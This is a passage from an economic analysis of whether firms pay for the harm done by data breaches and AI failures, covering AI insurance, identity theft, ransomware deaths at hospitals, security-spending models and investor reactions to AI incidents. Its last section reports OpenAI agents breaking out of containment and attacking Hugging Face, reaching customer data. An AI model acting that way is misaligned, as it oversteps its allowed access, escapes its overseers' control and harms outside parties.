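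Several start-ups are trying to fill the gap. A LawAI post lists Armilla AI, Testudo, Vouch and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where the post's author works. For years, a few insurers have also sold performance guarantees, which pay out if an AI system does a narrow task worse than promised. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers can price these guarantees, because the task is well defined and the system has a track record, but they doubt the same approach would work for the broader dangers of general-purpose models.

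*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies lack of information as the main obstacle. Insurers can't see which models their clients use, what they use them for, or whether the controls they describe exist. CSIS adds that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify this information.

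Frontier developers need far more cover than these start-ups' ordinary customers. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered setting aside investors' money to settle claims, because insurers were reluctant to offer enough cover. A year later, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the document that American companies publish before selling shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned in the filing that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity or expertise. Sellers notes that Anthropic's insurance had not fully covered its $1.5bn copyright settlement.

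A developer that pays its own claims faces no moral hazard, because it keeps the full benefit of avoiding those claims. But no insurer inspects its work, and the people it harms can recover only what it can afford to pay.

### Insurers as private regulators

Some people in the new industry want insurers to make AI safer as well as pay claims. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist argue that Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance in Philadelphia rewarded safe building and punished reckless building, and that insurance could do the same for AI. Dattani and Kvist, who founded AIUC, make a similar case in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, where they combine insurance with safety standards and independent audits. All three work for or advise a company that would profit if insurers took on this role.

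Fire insurers had some advantages that AI insurers lack. House fires were common enough for insurers to estimate how often they happened, and an inspector could see whether a building was made of brick or wood. AI insurers will soon have similar data on routine failures, such as customer-service chatbots that give wrong answers. They have no data on catastrophes, and each new model may fail in ways that the last one didn't. They could base premiums on safety tests instead of past losses, but nobody knows how much a better test result reduces the chance of a disaster.

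Insurers may find it easier to verify precautions at frontier AI developers than at the companies they covered for cyber risks. An insurer with thousands of clients paying $20,000 each can't send experts to all of them. There are only a few frontier developers, and a $50m annual premium from one of them would fund a permanent team of inspectors. Deciding what the inspectors should look for is harder. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that even AI developers don't agree on how to make their systems safe, so an insurer has no accepted list of precautions to reward.

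The small number of AI developers makes it harder for an insurer to find independent risks. It can't spread its risk over five clients the way it can over 5,000. If it instead insures the businesses that use AI, a flaw in one popular model could affect many of them at once.

Insurance also can't regulate a developer that doesn't buy it. Some advocates therefore want the law to require cover, at least for catastrophes. One proposal would encourage developers to set up a specialist insurer or a mutual, an insurer that its clients own together. Members of a mutual would help pay for each other's accidents, so each would have a reason to insist that the others take care. The proposal would forbid developers to rely on a captive, an insurer owned by the one developer it covers, because a captive provides no outside scrutiny.

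Compulsory cover could make a developer bear a larger share of the harm it causes, because it would pay in advance for harm that would otherwise bankrupt it. In the earlier example, an AI failure does $40bn of harm and costs its developer $1bn, a fortieth of the total. If the law required $10bn of cover, and courts held the developer liable for at least that much, the premium would reflect a quarter of the harm. The developer would gain from being careful only if the insurer could recognise care and charge less for it. With a flat premium, the law would compensate more victims but do little to prevent the accident.

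A $10bn policy would also be very large for a single client, since cyber insurers collect only $16.6bn a year in premiums worldwide. The worst cases could cost far more. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would exceed any plausible policy and bankrupt the developer, so the developer has no financial reason to care whether the harm is that large or larger still. The essay instead proposes punitive damages, which go beyond compensation. Developers would pay them for smaller accidents that they can afford to pay for, if those accidents show that they were running a much bigger risk.

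Any such scheme depends on the law making developers liable, and California has so far taken a different approach. Schwarcz and Wolff note in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that the state's 2025 AI safety law requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards, but limits financial penalties to $1m. That gives insurers little liability to price. The reports could still help insurers eventually by supplying some of the missing data. In cybersecurity, the US government did not pass a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report incidents until 2022, ten years after the Washington meeting.

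## Whether breach penalties are too small and whether firms respond to them

Most large companies pay little for a data breach relative to their size. The second premise is that these penalties are also smaller than the harm breaches do, so firms take too little care. Whether that is true depends on how much breaches harm everyone else. Identity theft is the best-measured of these harms, though it is hard to say how much of it breaches cause.

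### What identity theft costs

In *Victims of Identity Theft, 2021*, Harrell and Thompson (2023) use a US Justice Department survey to estimate that 23.9 million people, or 9% of US residents aged 16 or over, had been victims of identity theft in the previous year. Their losses came to $16.4bn, including money that banks and card companies later refunded. Most cases were minor. In 76% of all cases, the thief misused only one existing account, such as a credit card. Only 12% of victims were out of pocket when interviewed, and their median loss was $100. Victims who had resolved the problem had typically spent an hour on it.

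A minority fared much worse. When thieves opened new accounts in a victim's name and took something, they took an average of $3,430, and about 10% of all victims found the experience severely distressing. Experian's *U.S. Fraud and Identity Theft Losses Topped $15.8 Billion In 2025* cites a survey in which only 13% of people who had asked a non-profit for help had resolved their problems within a week.

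The losses average about $685 per victim. Victims also spent an average of 4.6 hours on the problem, worth about $140 at $30 an hour. The average theft therefore costs around $820, not counting distress.

Only 21% of victims knew how the thief had obtained their information, and 16% of those said it came from files held by an employer or other organisation. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) estimates that corporate breaches cause up to 35% of known identity thefts. The 16% and 35% figures could both be too low, because people notice when someone steals their wallet but may never learn that a company leaked their data.

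Another approach is to compare people who received a breach notice with people who didn't. NCJA's *Bureau of Justice Statistics releases identity theft data* reports that 24% of identity theft victims in 2021 had learned of a breach in the past year, compared with 11% of other people. This implies that about 18% of people who received a notice suffered identity theft, against 8% of those who didn't. The breaches may not have caused the whole gap of ten percentage points, since people with more accounts receive more notices and also have more accounts that can be stolen from. iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?* gives a much lower estimate, a chance of around 2% that a breach leads to identity theft.

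### A rough internalised share

We can estimate what part of the harm a firm pays for by comparing these figures with the costs of Target's 2013 breach. Target's direct expenses were $292m, or about $4 for each of the 70 million people affected, and its market value fell by $890m, or about $13 each. The table shows Target's share of the total harm under three assumptions about how often exposure leads to identity theft. We get the 26% in the last row by assuming that breaches cause 35% of all identity theft and that about 32 million people receive a notice each year.

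| Chance that exposure leads to identity theft | Harm to others, per person exposed | Firm's share if it loses $4 per person | Firm's share if it loses $13 per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $16 | 20% | 44% |
| 10% | $82 | 5% | 13% |
| 26% | $213 | 2% | 6% |

The firm's share could be anywhere from a fiftieth to almost half. The top row is probably the closest for card numbers, because a bank can cancel a card. The lower rows are more plausible for social security numbers, which thieves can use for years. The figures leave out distress and the cost of replacing cards, and including these would lower the firm's share. The figures also double-count any compensation that Target paid to victims, and correcting this would raise the share.

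Target's breach was also unusually large. A firm's costs rise only weakly with the number of people affected, so firms probably pay the smallest share of the harm in the biggest breaches. In a small breach, the firm may pay more than the total harm, as KT did.

### Deaths after attacks on hospitals

Some attacks do harm that nobody can reverse, unlike a theft that a bank can refund. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) studied ransomware attacks on American hospitals using records from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. They compared patients who were in hospital when an attack began with patients who had already left, then made the same comparison at similar hospitals elsewhere in the state that had not been attacked. The second comparison matters because patients who stay longer tend to be sicker.

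Neprash and colleagues found that an attack raised a patient's chance of dying in hospital by 1.27 percentage points, compared with an average of about 3.7%. When they compared attacked hospitals with hospitals that were attacked later, the increase was 1.40 points. An earlier draft, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay's *Hacked to Pieces?*, found smaller increases and no matching rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge. Some of the patients who died in hospital may therefore have died only a little sooner than they would have anyway.

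SecureWorld (2024) reports an estimate that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. At $10m a life, close to the values that US regulators use, those deaths represent $420m to $670m of harm, or $2.6m to $4.1m for each of the 163 hospitals in the draft. The average hospital in the draft lost about $1.5m in revenue, or 0.66% of its annual total. By these figures, a hospital bears between 27% and 37% of the combined harm from the deaths and its lost revenue. The true share could be lower, because the death estimate leaves out patients who aren't on Medicare, or higher, because the revenue figure leaves out the hospital's repair and legal costs.

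*Ransomware Attacks, ED Visits and Inpatient Admissions in Targeted and Nearby Hospitals* (2024) reports that emergency visits at nearby hospitals rose by 15% during one attack on four facilities. But Neprash and colleagues found no significant increase in deaths at neighbouring hospitals.

Leaked records may also harm patients, though less obviously than the locked computers that caused these deaths. Krebs on Security (2019) describes a Vanderbilt University study of more than 3,000 hospitals, about a tenth of which had suffered a data breach. Death rates among heart patients rose in the months and years after a breach, and the researchers blamed the security measures that hospitals introduced in response. If they are right, a hospital that rushes to tighten its security under pressure could harm its patients.

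### The case that firms already do enough

Many economists would still hesitate to conclude that firms are negligent. Thieves misuse only a minority of the records they take. Banks refund most card fraud, and a typical victim loses an hour but no money. Spending little to prevent small losses is sensible, and Romanosky allowed that firms may be doing this.

However, a bank's refund only moves the loss from the customer to the bank. The breached company pays for it only if the bank can recover the money through a lawsuit or the card networks' rules. A small average harm also adds up across many people. Even if only 2% of Target's 70 million customers had suffered an average identity theft, the harm would have been about $1.1bn, almost four times Target's direct expenses and somewhat more than the fall in its market value. The objection is stronger for a breach of card numbers alone, where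 the average theft is smaller.

Event studies can't detect most of this harm, because a fraud that nobody can trace to the company costs its shareholders nothing.

Firms may also protect their own customers too little. *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a Bank of Canada paper, models a market where clients can't see how much a firm spends on security, so the firm gains too few clients by spending more. A regulator can correct this by setting a minimum security standard or by making firms bear more of their clients' losses.

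### How much security is worth buying

Even a firm that pays for all the harm shouldn't try to prevent every breach. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much it should spend. Let L be the loss from a breach multiplied by the chance that someone attempts one, and let v be the chance that an attempt succeeds if the firm buys no further protection. The expected loss is then vL. If the firm spends z, the chance of success falls from v to S(z, v), and the firm's net gain is

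(v − S(z, v)) × L − z

The firm should keep spending until an extra dollar reduces its expected loss by exactly one dollar. Gordon and Loeb assume that every extra dollar helps, but by less than the one before. For two broad classes of function, they show that the best amount never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss:

S = v / (αz + 1)^β, where α > 0 and β ≥ 1

S = v^(αz + 1), where α > 0

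In both formulas, a higher α means that money buys more protection. With the upper formula, the ceiling is (β/(β + 1))^(β + 1), which is 25% when β is 1 and approaches 37% as β grows. With the lower formula, each extra dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, and the ceiling is exactly 1/e.

A firm with a 10% chance each year of losing $100m has an expected annual loss of $10m. If protection works as in the lower formula, the most that could be worth spending is $3.7m, which would cut the chance of a breach to 3.7%. The firm would spend less if protection worked better, because it could reach a low risk for less money, and also if protection worked worse, because the extra dollars would be wasted. Gordon and Loeb also find that it may be best to leave very vulnerable data unprotected if securing it would cost too much.

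The 37% ceiling doesn't always hold. In the earlier example, a $4m safeguard that halved an expected loss of $10m was worth buying, although it cost 40% of that loss. The firm had to buy all of that safeguard or none of it, while in both of Gordon and Loeb's formulas it can buy protection a dollar at a time. Other smooth formulas can also justify spending more than 37%. Gordon and Loeb also exclude catastrophic losses from their model, because a firm would pay more than the expected loss to avoid one.

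The model gives some support to the view that firms already do enough, since it can be rational for a firm to spend far less on security than its expected loss. But L includes only the firm's own loss. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015) added harm to others to the model in *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms*. They found that the best level of spending for society exceeds the firm's own best level by at most 37% of the expected value of that harm.

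Suppose the breach above does $400m of harm in total, of which the firm bears a quarter. The expected harm to others is $30m a year, which could raise the right level of spending by at most $11m. If protection works as it did before, the right level is $8.8m instead of $3.7m, and the chance of a breach is 0.9% instead of 3.7%. A firm that considers only its own loss spends less than half of what it should and runs four times the risk. In Kamiya and colleagues' model, where protection becomes expensive more quickly, the same firm would run only twice the risk. How much it matters that a firm bears a low share of the harm depends on how well extra security works, which researchers know even less about than the harm.

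### Security that protects other firms

A firm's security also affects other firms. In 2014 hackers stole 56 million card numbers from Home Depot, an American home improvement chain. According to *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024), they got into its network with a login stolen from one of its suppliers. Better security at the supplier might have saved Home Depot a great deal of money, but the supplier had little reason to consider that saving when it set its own security budget.

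Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal analysed this problem in a 2003 paper on interdependent security. One of their examples was an airline that screens its own passengers' bags but can still lose a plane to a bag that another airline failed to screen.

Suppose two firms share a network. Each has a 20% yearly chance of a successful direct attack, half of these attacks spread to the other firm, and a breach costs a firm $100m however it happens. A safeguard stops direct attacks but not those that arrive through the partner. If the partner has the safeguard, buying one cuts a firm's risk from 20% to zero and saves it $20m a year on average. If the partner doesn't, buying one cuts the risk from 28% to 10% and saves only $18m.

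At a price of $19m, each firm will buy the safeguard only if it expects the other to. At $21m neither will buy it, and each faces an expected loss of $28m, even though both would be better off if they both bought it. Nobody outside the two firms suffers in this example, and each firm pays for its own losses in full. They still buy too little protection because each ignores the risk it creates for the other.

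The White House Council of Economic Advisers calls this kind of result "rational underinvestment" in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018). One firm's security spending can also harm other firms. A thief who can't break into one shop's network may try the shop next door, in which case some of what the first shop spends only moves the crime. Nobody has measured which effect is larger across the economy, but because firms are linked through suppliers and shared software, security likely helps other firms more than it harms them.

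### What firms change after a breach

If penalties work, they should change how firms behave. Kamiya and colleagues compared attacked firms with similar unattacked firms over the three years after each attack. They found that the attacked firms became 19 percentage points more likely to have a board that explicitly oversaw risk. The published version of the study also reports that these firms strengthened their information technology.

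Chief executives of attacked firms lost little. Their total pay didn't change significantly and they were no more likely to leave, although the share of their pay that came from bonuses fell by five percentage points. Boards also replaced some of the executives' stock options with restricted shares. An option gains value if the share price rises sharply but can't fall below zero, so it rewards risk-taking more than a share does. The pay results come from only 88 yearly observations, too few to rule out modest cuts. Kamiya and colleagues cite another study in which directors of breached firms became more likely to leave. Equifax replaced its heads of information and security eight days after announcing its breach.

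Kamiya and colleagues' model suggests that the firms made these changes because they had learned that their defences were weaker, or breaches more expensive, than they had thought, even though the changes look like responses to a penalty.

A penalty works mainly by making every firm that might suffer a breach more careful in advance. Reforms at breached firms are therefore poor evidence of deterrence, because a breach that cost a firm nothing could still prompt reforms by revealing a hole in its defences. A firm might also reform because it learned how much breaches cost. That reform would reflect both the penalty and what the firm learned from the breach, since a firm can learn that a penalty is large only if it is large.

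One way to separate the effect of learning from that of penalties is to study firms that learned something without being penalised. Hydari and colleagues cite a study by Zhuang and co-authors in which firms improved their security after someone told them they were vulnerable. Information can therefore change firms' behaviour without their first being penalised, perhaps because many don't know how exposed they are. But these firms already had some reason to care about a breach, so the result doesn't show that information would work if breaches carried no penalty.

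Rivals of a breached firm also learn from its breach without bearing its losses. Their share prices fall slightly, which could equally mean that investors expect them to spend more on security or that investors think they will be attacked next. Rivals' security budgets would help settle the question, but companies rarely publish them.

### Notification laws as a test

Breach notification laws come closer to changing the penalty alone. When a state passes one, companies there face a higher expected cost if they lose data, whether or not they have learned anything about their own defences. States passed these laws in different years, so researchers can compare states that had one with states that didn't yet.

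Romanosky and colleagues estimated in 2011, using identity theft reports to the Federal Trade Commission, that breach notification laws reduced identity theft by about 6%. Schneier on Security's *State Data Breach Notification Laws* reports that an earlier version of the study, with fewer years of data, found a reduction of only 2%. That result was not statistically significant. The effect is modest, but breaches cause only part of all identity theft. If they cause 35% of it and the laws affected no other kind, a 6% fall in the total means that theft from breaches fell by about 17%.

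Better security at companies may not explain all of the drop in identity theft. A notice also lets people cancel a card or freeze their credit before a thief can use their data, which would reduce identity theft even if companies leaked as much as before. But people who receive a notice may also watch their accounts more closely and report more thefts, which would hide part of any improvement.

Hydari and colleagues doubt that companies fear the laws, because customers don't seem to punish companies for breaches. They compared sales at 188 Home Depot stores within three miles of a Lowe's, its main rival, with sales at 114 stores that had no Lowe's that close. If the breach had driven customers away, sales should have fallen more at the stores near a Lowe's. They found no such difference in the weeks after Home Depot announced the breach.

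The sales estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of more than 15%, but the estimate for store visits makes a fall of more than about 5% unlikely. The comparison would also miss customers who avoided both kinds of store. Even if customers stay, the laws can still deter companies through lawsuits, regulators, and managers' fear of losing customers, whether or not that fear is justified.

An average effect also hides differences among the laws. Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work* describes a later study that distinguishes them by whether companies must tell regulators, who can enforce the law, and how likely harm must be before a company has to notify people. Comparing laws that let victims sue with laws that only require notice would better show how much the threat of having to pay adds to the effect of required disclosure.

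## How investors, customers and courts have responded to AI failures

AI failures have a much shorter financial record than data breaches. Researchers have published few event studies of them, most of the lawsuits are unresolved, and some of the companies involved have no public share price. *Mapping the unknown* (Alfi and Cone, 2026) adds that the total cost of AI incidents is unknown because nobody tracks them consistently. The existing evidence is relevant to the third premise, that investors, customers, courts and insurers would punish AI failures no more heavily than breaches.

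### The event studies

Song, Deng and Wang (2024) conducted the first event study of AI failures in *Are companies better off with AI?* They examined 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that they lowered the companies' value. Small firms lost more than large ones, as in Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali's data on cyber-attacks. Recent failures caused larger losses than older ones. Accuracy failures hurt share prices most, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness.

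That order makes more sense if investors mainly care whether the product works than if they are punishing harm, because a safety failure can injure someone, while many wrong answers do no damage. But the sample is too small to put much weight on the order. If the 120 failures divide evenly, each type has only 30. If their CARs also vary as much as those in Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali's data, the average CARs of two types would have to differ by about 1.9 percentage points to be statistically significant.

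*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) found a far larger loss, with an average CAR of -21.04%. But the study covered only five American firms, so one disaster could account for most of the loss. A 75% fall in one firm's shares would produce an average loss of 15% even if the other four lost nothing. Firms with AI incidents also had weaker cash flow and a higher risk of bankruptcy than other firms, but this could be because struggling firms have more incidents. Shares in the financial industry as a whole fell by just 0.13% over three days.

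In 2012 a faulty trading program cost Knight Capital nearly half a billion dollars in less than an hour, and the firm had to sell itself to a rival. IMD's *From low-code to vibe code* describes the program as AI-powered, but the cause was old code that Knight had reactivated by mistake. Knight bore almost all of the loss itself, and the traders on the other side of its orders gained, so its collapse is weak evidence of how investors treat a firm that harms other people.

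Share prices react less to an AI incident when the company has already disclosed the risk, according to a short article by Jiang, Neyland, Wang and Zhang (2026), cited in *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026). Warning investors may therefore reduce a company's losses on the day of a failure.

A company that warns investors may still be punished for a failure, because its share price may already include part of the loss, as it does with an expected fine. If a warning leads investors to see a 20% chance of a $500m loss, they take $100m off the company's value at once, and an event study of the failure would not measure that drop. Alternatively, large companies may both write more warnings and lose a smaller percentage of their value, in which case the warnings make no difference.

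AI news also tends to move other companies' shares, which makes the industry index a less reliable benchmark than it is for breaches. For example, shares in the publishers Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer fell after Anthropic released a legal tool in February 2026 (Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen, 2026, *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions*). If a failure at one AI company raises its rivals' shares, the index rises too, and the company's loss against the index looks larger than it was. If the failure lowers shares across the industry, the loss looks smaller.

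### Harm or a weak product?

The best-known share price fall after an AI failure followed an error that hurt almost nobody. In February 2023 Google advertised Bard, its new chatbot, with an answer that wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 7.7% on the day reporters pointed out the mistake, cutting the company's market value by about $100bn. The S&P 500 fell 1.1% that day, so the wider market explains only a small part of the drop. The AI Incident Database's *Google shareholders* page lists the shareholders as a party the error harmed.

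Investors were also nervous because Microsoft had unveiled a chatbot for its Bing search engine the day before, and the Bard error suggested that Google was falling behind. Microsoft's shares hardly moved when reporters found mistakes in its own demonstration, including wrong figures from a clothing company's accounts. By mid-May Alphabet's shares were above their level before the error. Customers didn't leave Google either, since its search revenue grew by about 8% that year.

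A year later, Google's Gemini chatbot produced historically inaccurate pictures of people, including black soldiers in Nazi uniforms. On a Thursday, Google stopped it from generating pictures of people. Alphabet's shares barely moved on Friday, then fell 4.4% on Monday, when the market was almost flat. The delay makes it harder to attribute the fall to the pictures, although the controversy grew over the weekend. Some people found the pictures offensive, but investors also worried that Google couldn't release a reliable AI product. The shares recovered within a month, helped by reports that Apple might use Gemini in the iPhone. Google's search revenue for that quarter was 14% higher than a year earlier.

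Zillow, an American property website, lost a larger share of its value in 2021. It had used a pricing algorithm to buy houses and had paid too much for many of them, which benefited the sellers. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) puts the cost that Zillow reported at about $304m. Its shares fell by around a quarter in a day when it announced that it would close its house-buying business.

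In all three cases, the price fall is a poor measure of the harm to other people, because investors were judging whether a product worked or a business could make money. A company that fears such a fall has a good reason to make its AI accurate, but it has a reason to prevent harm to outsiders only if work on accuracy also does so, or if somebody can make the company pay for the harm.

Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors (GM), faced heavy consequences after one of its vehicles injured a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023. Another car hit the pedestrian and threw her in front of the Cruise vehicle, which ran into her and then dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because the company had not been open with regulators about the dragging. Allmendinger and colleagues note that Cruise recalled the software in all 950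 of its vehicles.

An event study could not easily isolate investors' reaction to the suspension, because on the same day GM published its quarterly results and withdrew its profit forecast over a strike. GM's accounts are more useful. Chincholikar and Chawla found a reported cost of about $478m, roughly 0.3% of GM's revenue that year. At the end of 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, after investing more than $10bn in it.

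Press reports put the pedestrian's settlement at $8m to $12m, so GM's reported cost was about 40 times the most she is likely to have received. This comparison exaggerates how harshly GM was treated for one accident, because the regulators were also trying to prevent others. But it shows that when a company needs a permit to operate and a regulator takes it away, the company's losses can far exceed the harm it has done.

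### Pricing the risk in advance

Investors can also lower their valuation of a company before anything has gone wrong. That would give the company an incentive to take care even if it never has an accident.

Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, tested whether shares in companies that manage AI risks badly fell after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They reasoned that the release made investors think harder about those risks. Their measure of how well a company manages them was its ESG rating, a score for environmental, social and governance practices. They left out technology companies, so the results concern businesses that use AI rather than those that build it.

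In their model, the chance p that a company has an AI accident is

p = p₀ + η × z × (1 − s)²

where p₀ is the chance of an accident without AI, z is how heavily the company uses AI, and s is how well it manages social risks, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The constant η sets how much AI adds to the danger. Because the last term is squared, improvements matter most at badly run companies. If η is 10% and a company uses AI as heavily as possible, raising s from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts the chance of an accident by 2.8 percentage points. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 cuts it by only 0.8 points.

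The company's value is then

(normal cash flow − p × average loss in an accident) / (r + λ)

where r is the return that investors would require without the danger of an accident, and λ is the extra return they demand for bearing it. A dangerous company loses value twice, because investors expect it to earn less and also because they require a higher return. A small change in the required return can matter a lot. A company that earns $1bn a year indefinitely is worth $12.5bn if investors require 8%, but about 3% less if they require 8.25%.

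Companies in the bottom fifth of ESG ratings had a CAR of -2.9% from the day before the release to ten trading days after it, compared with about +1.0% for those in the top fifth. The gap was wider among companies more exposed to AI, and it came mainly from the social part of the ratings, especially privacy and data security. Options that pay out if a share price collapses became relatively more expensive for companies with poor ratings. But analysts didn't change their earnings forecasts. Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that investors were demanding a higher return for the risk of a disaster. They found a similar pattern a year later, when OpenAI's board unexpectedly removed its chief executive, Sam Altman.

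The gap may partly reflect news about interest rates. On the day ChatGPT came out, the chairman of the Federal Reserve signalled slower rate rises, and the S&P 500 rose by 3.1%. Companies with poor ratings may respond differently to interest rates, although that wouldn't easily explain why the gap was wider among companies more exposed to AI.

The later returns are also too large to be mainly compensation for risk, which is how Ceccarelli and Wang interpret them. Among companies heavily exposed to AI, those with poor ratings outperformed those with good ratings by a cumulative 55% or so in 2023 and 2024. If investors had expected that extra return, the poorly rated companies' shares would have had to start about 35% cheaper, but the gap that opened after ChatGPT's release was only four points. Most of the later gain must have been a surprise. Companies with poor ratings may have benefited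 more from AI than anyone expected, in which case investors who had marked down their shares were wrong.

Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, looked for a continuing price on AI risk rather than a reaction on one date. She sorted 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 by type of AI risk and measured each type's daily coverage. She then estimated how each company's shares moved when coverage was unexpectedly heavy. If investors want to be paid for bearing a risk, the shares most sensitive to it should have different average returns from the least sensitive.

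Shen found reliable evidence of this only for misinformation, where the most sensitive shares earned about half a percentage point more a month after standard adjustments. Coverage in this category peaked around events such as the passage of the European Union's AI Act and American executive orders on AI, and Shen suggests that investors were responding to how clear AI policy was. The higher return was therefore probably not a penalty for spreading false information. Failures of AI systems, a separate category, didn't produce a usable measure.

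Financial theory gives a reason not to expect a risk premium. Someone who owns shares in 500 companies loses little when one of them has an accident, and so doesn't need a higher return for bearing that risk. The accident still reduces the company's profits, and investors who expect it will pay less for the shares. Shen's results are therefore compatible with heavy penalties for individual failures. They fit less well with Ceccarelli and Wang's model, in which investors demand extra compensation for the risk of a disaster at a single company.

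### Which failures companies warn investors about

Companies listed in the United States have to describe their material risks in their annual reports, and investors can sue them for misleading statements. Their warnings should therefore give some idea of which AI failures they expect to cost them money. Allmendinger and colleagues compared these warnings with 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases, using 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had built or used the systems involved. A language model sorted the incidents and warnings into 24 types of risk, and its labels closely matched a human coder's on samples of both.

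For 1,901 of the incidents, the company had filings from both before and after. For half of these (950), the company didn't mention that type of risk either beforehand or in its next filing. It mentioned the risk both times for 845, only afterwards for 99, and only beforehand for seven. The share of incidents that filings covered depended heavily on the kind of harm.

| Kind of incident | Number | Covered, earlier years | Covered, recent years | Covered, all years |
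|---|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | 796 | 39% (2016–19) | 81% (2024–26) | 67% |
| Representational harms | 203 | 15% (before 2024) | 97% (since) | 40% |
| Social system harms | 169 | 1% (before 2024) | 4% (since) | 2% |

A system failure is an error, breakdown or security weakness in an AI system. Representational harms are discriminatory or toxic outputs that affect groups or society. Social system harms damage public information, democratic processes or the distribution of power. For example, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%, and Alphabet's filings contained no warning of this kind.

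Filings also covered a smaller share of incidents when the victims were harder to identify. They left out the type of risk involved in 41% of incidents that harmed individuals or organisations, 53% of those that harmed groups, and 78% of those that harmed society.

The contrast between system failures and social harms held up when Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether it arose because the companies with the longest lists of warnings had more system failures. They shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents within a year. By chance, companies would have warned beforehand about 29% of the social system harms, but they had warned about only 1%. At the 13 companies that had both kinds of incident, the gap in earlier warnings was still 52 percentage points. The overall finding that half of incidents had no earlier warning is less certain because it depends on what counts as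 a match. If a warning about any AI harm counted, the share would fall to 26%.

These filings barely mention social harms, which suggests that companies expect to pay little for them. The people who draft the filings have a reason to include any risk that could prove expensive, because omitting it could lead to a lawsuit. Someone who suffers discrimination can complain or sue, and a customer whose software fails can stop paying for it. But when an AI system makes public information less reliable, the damage is spread over millions of people, none of whom has much of a legal claim. These are third-party harms, and a company's internalised share of them is probably close to zero.

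Allmendinger and colleagues are cautious about this inference because they "observe disclosures but not costs". A company may have paid for a harm without disclosing it, or the cost may have been too small to matter to a company of its size. Amazon had warned of the relevant risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple before 12 of its 72. The incidents included cases in which the companies' systems had injured workers or failed users.

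A warning also doesn't show that a failure is expensive, since warnings take little effort to write. Coverage of representational harms jumped from 15% to 97%, yet Song and colleagues had found that fairness failures hurt share prices least. Companies started to mention many types of AI risk together after ChatGPT came out, and some of their lawyers may have just adopted a longer standard list. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research that found a similar pattern in cybersecurity, where companies' warnings became a worse guide to later breaches after the SEC's 2011 guidance because companies then included them regardless of their exposure.

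The study leaves out private companies, even though OpenAI alone accounts for more incidents in the databases than any listed company except Alphabet.

Companies also warn about a type of risk much more readily than they admit to an incident. Chincholikar and Chawla examined 307 incidents at 21 listed companies and read the filings from the following 12 months. The companies specifically mentioned only four of the incidents. For three more, they reported a related lawsuit or investigation without properly describing the incident. For another 278, the filings contained only general language about the technology or the harm, and for the remaining 22 they contained neither.

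The incidents that appeared in the filings mostly involved a financial loss or a formal legal process, as at Zillow and GM. Severe incidents were not clearly more likely to appear than limited ones. Companies reported something substantial about 2 of 42 severe incidents and 4 of 215 limited ones, but with so few cases, the test would probably miss even a threefold difference. Investors can still learn about an incident from the news, but they can't learn what it cost from most filings.

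### After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the clearest case so far of a frontier developer harming a third party. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California's complaint describes about 700 AI agents attacking the platform for roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents had reached five customer datasets. OpenAI wasn't publicly traded at the time, so nobody can measure investors' reaction as they could for Google.

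Hugging Face was forgiving after OpenAI's models attacked it. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, reports that Hugging Face's chief executive thanked OpenAI's team and called the attack "quite mind-blowing". OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to the same models' defensive abilities, which made it a user of OpenAI's security programme. Klonick argues that OpenAI's account of the incident "doubles as an advertisement" because it presented a containment failure as proof of the models' capability, shortly before OpenAI planned to sell shares to the public.

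If investors and customers see a failure as a sign of strong technology, it can raise a developer's value. OpenAI's agents harmed an outside company but made OpenAI's technology look strong, while Bard's mistake harmed nobody but made Google's look weak. A data breach has no such upside, because losing files does not impress customers.

But Klonick quotes a security specialist, Jake Williams, who suspected poor controls at OpenAI and asked why any business would trust the company with sensitive data again. Without a share price or detailed sales figures, we can't tell which reaction was more common among customers.

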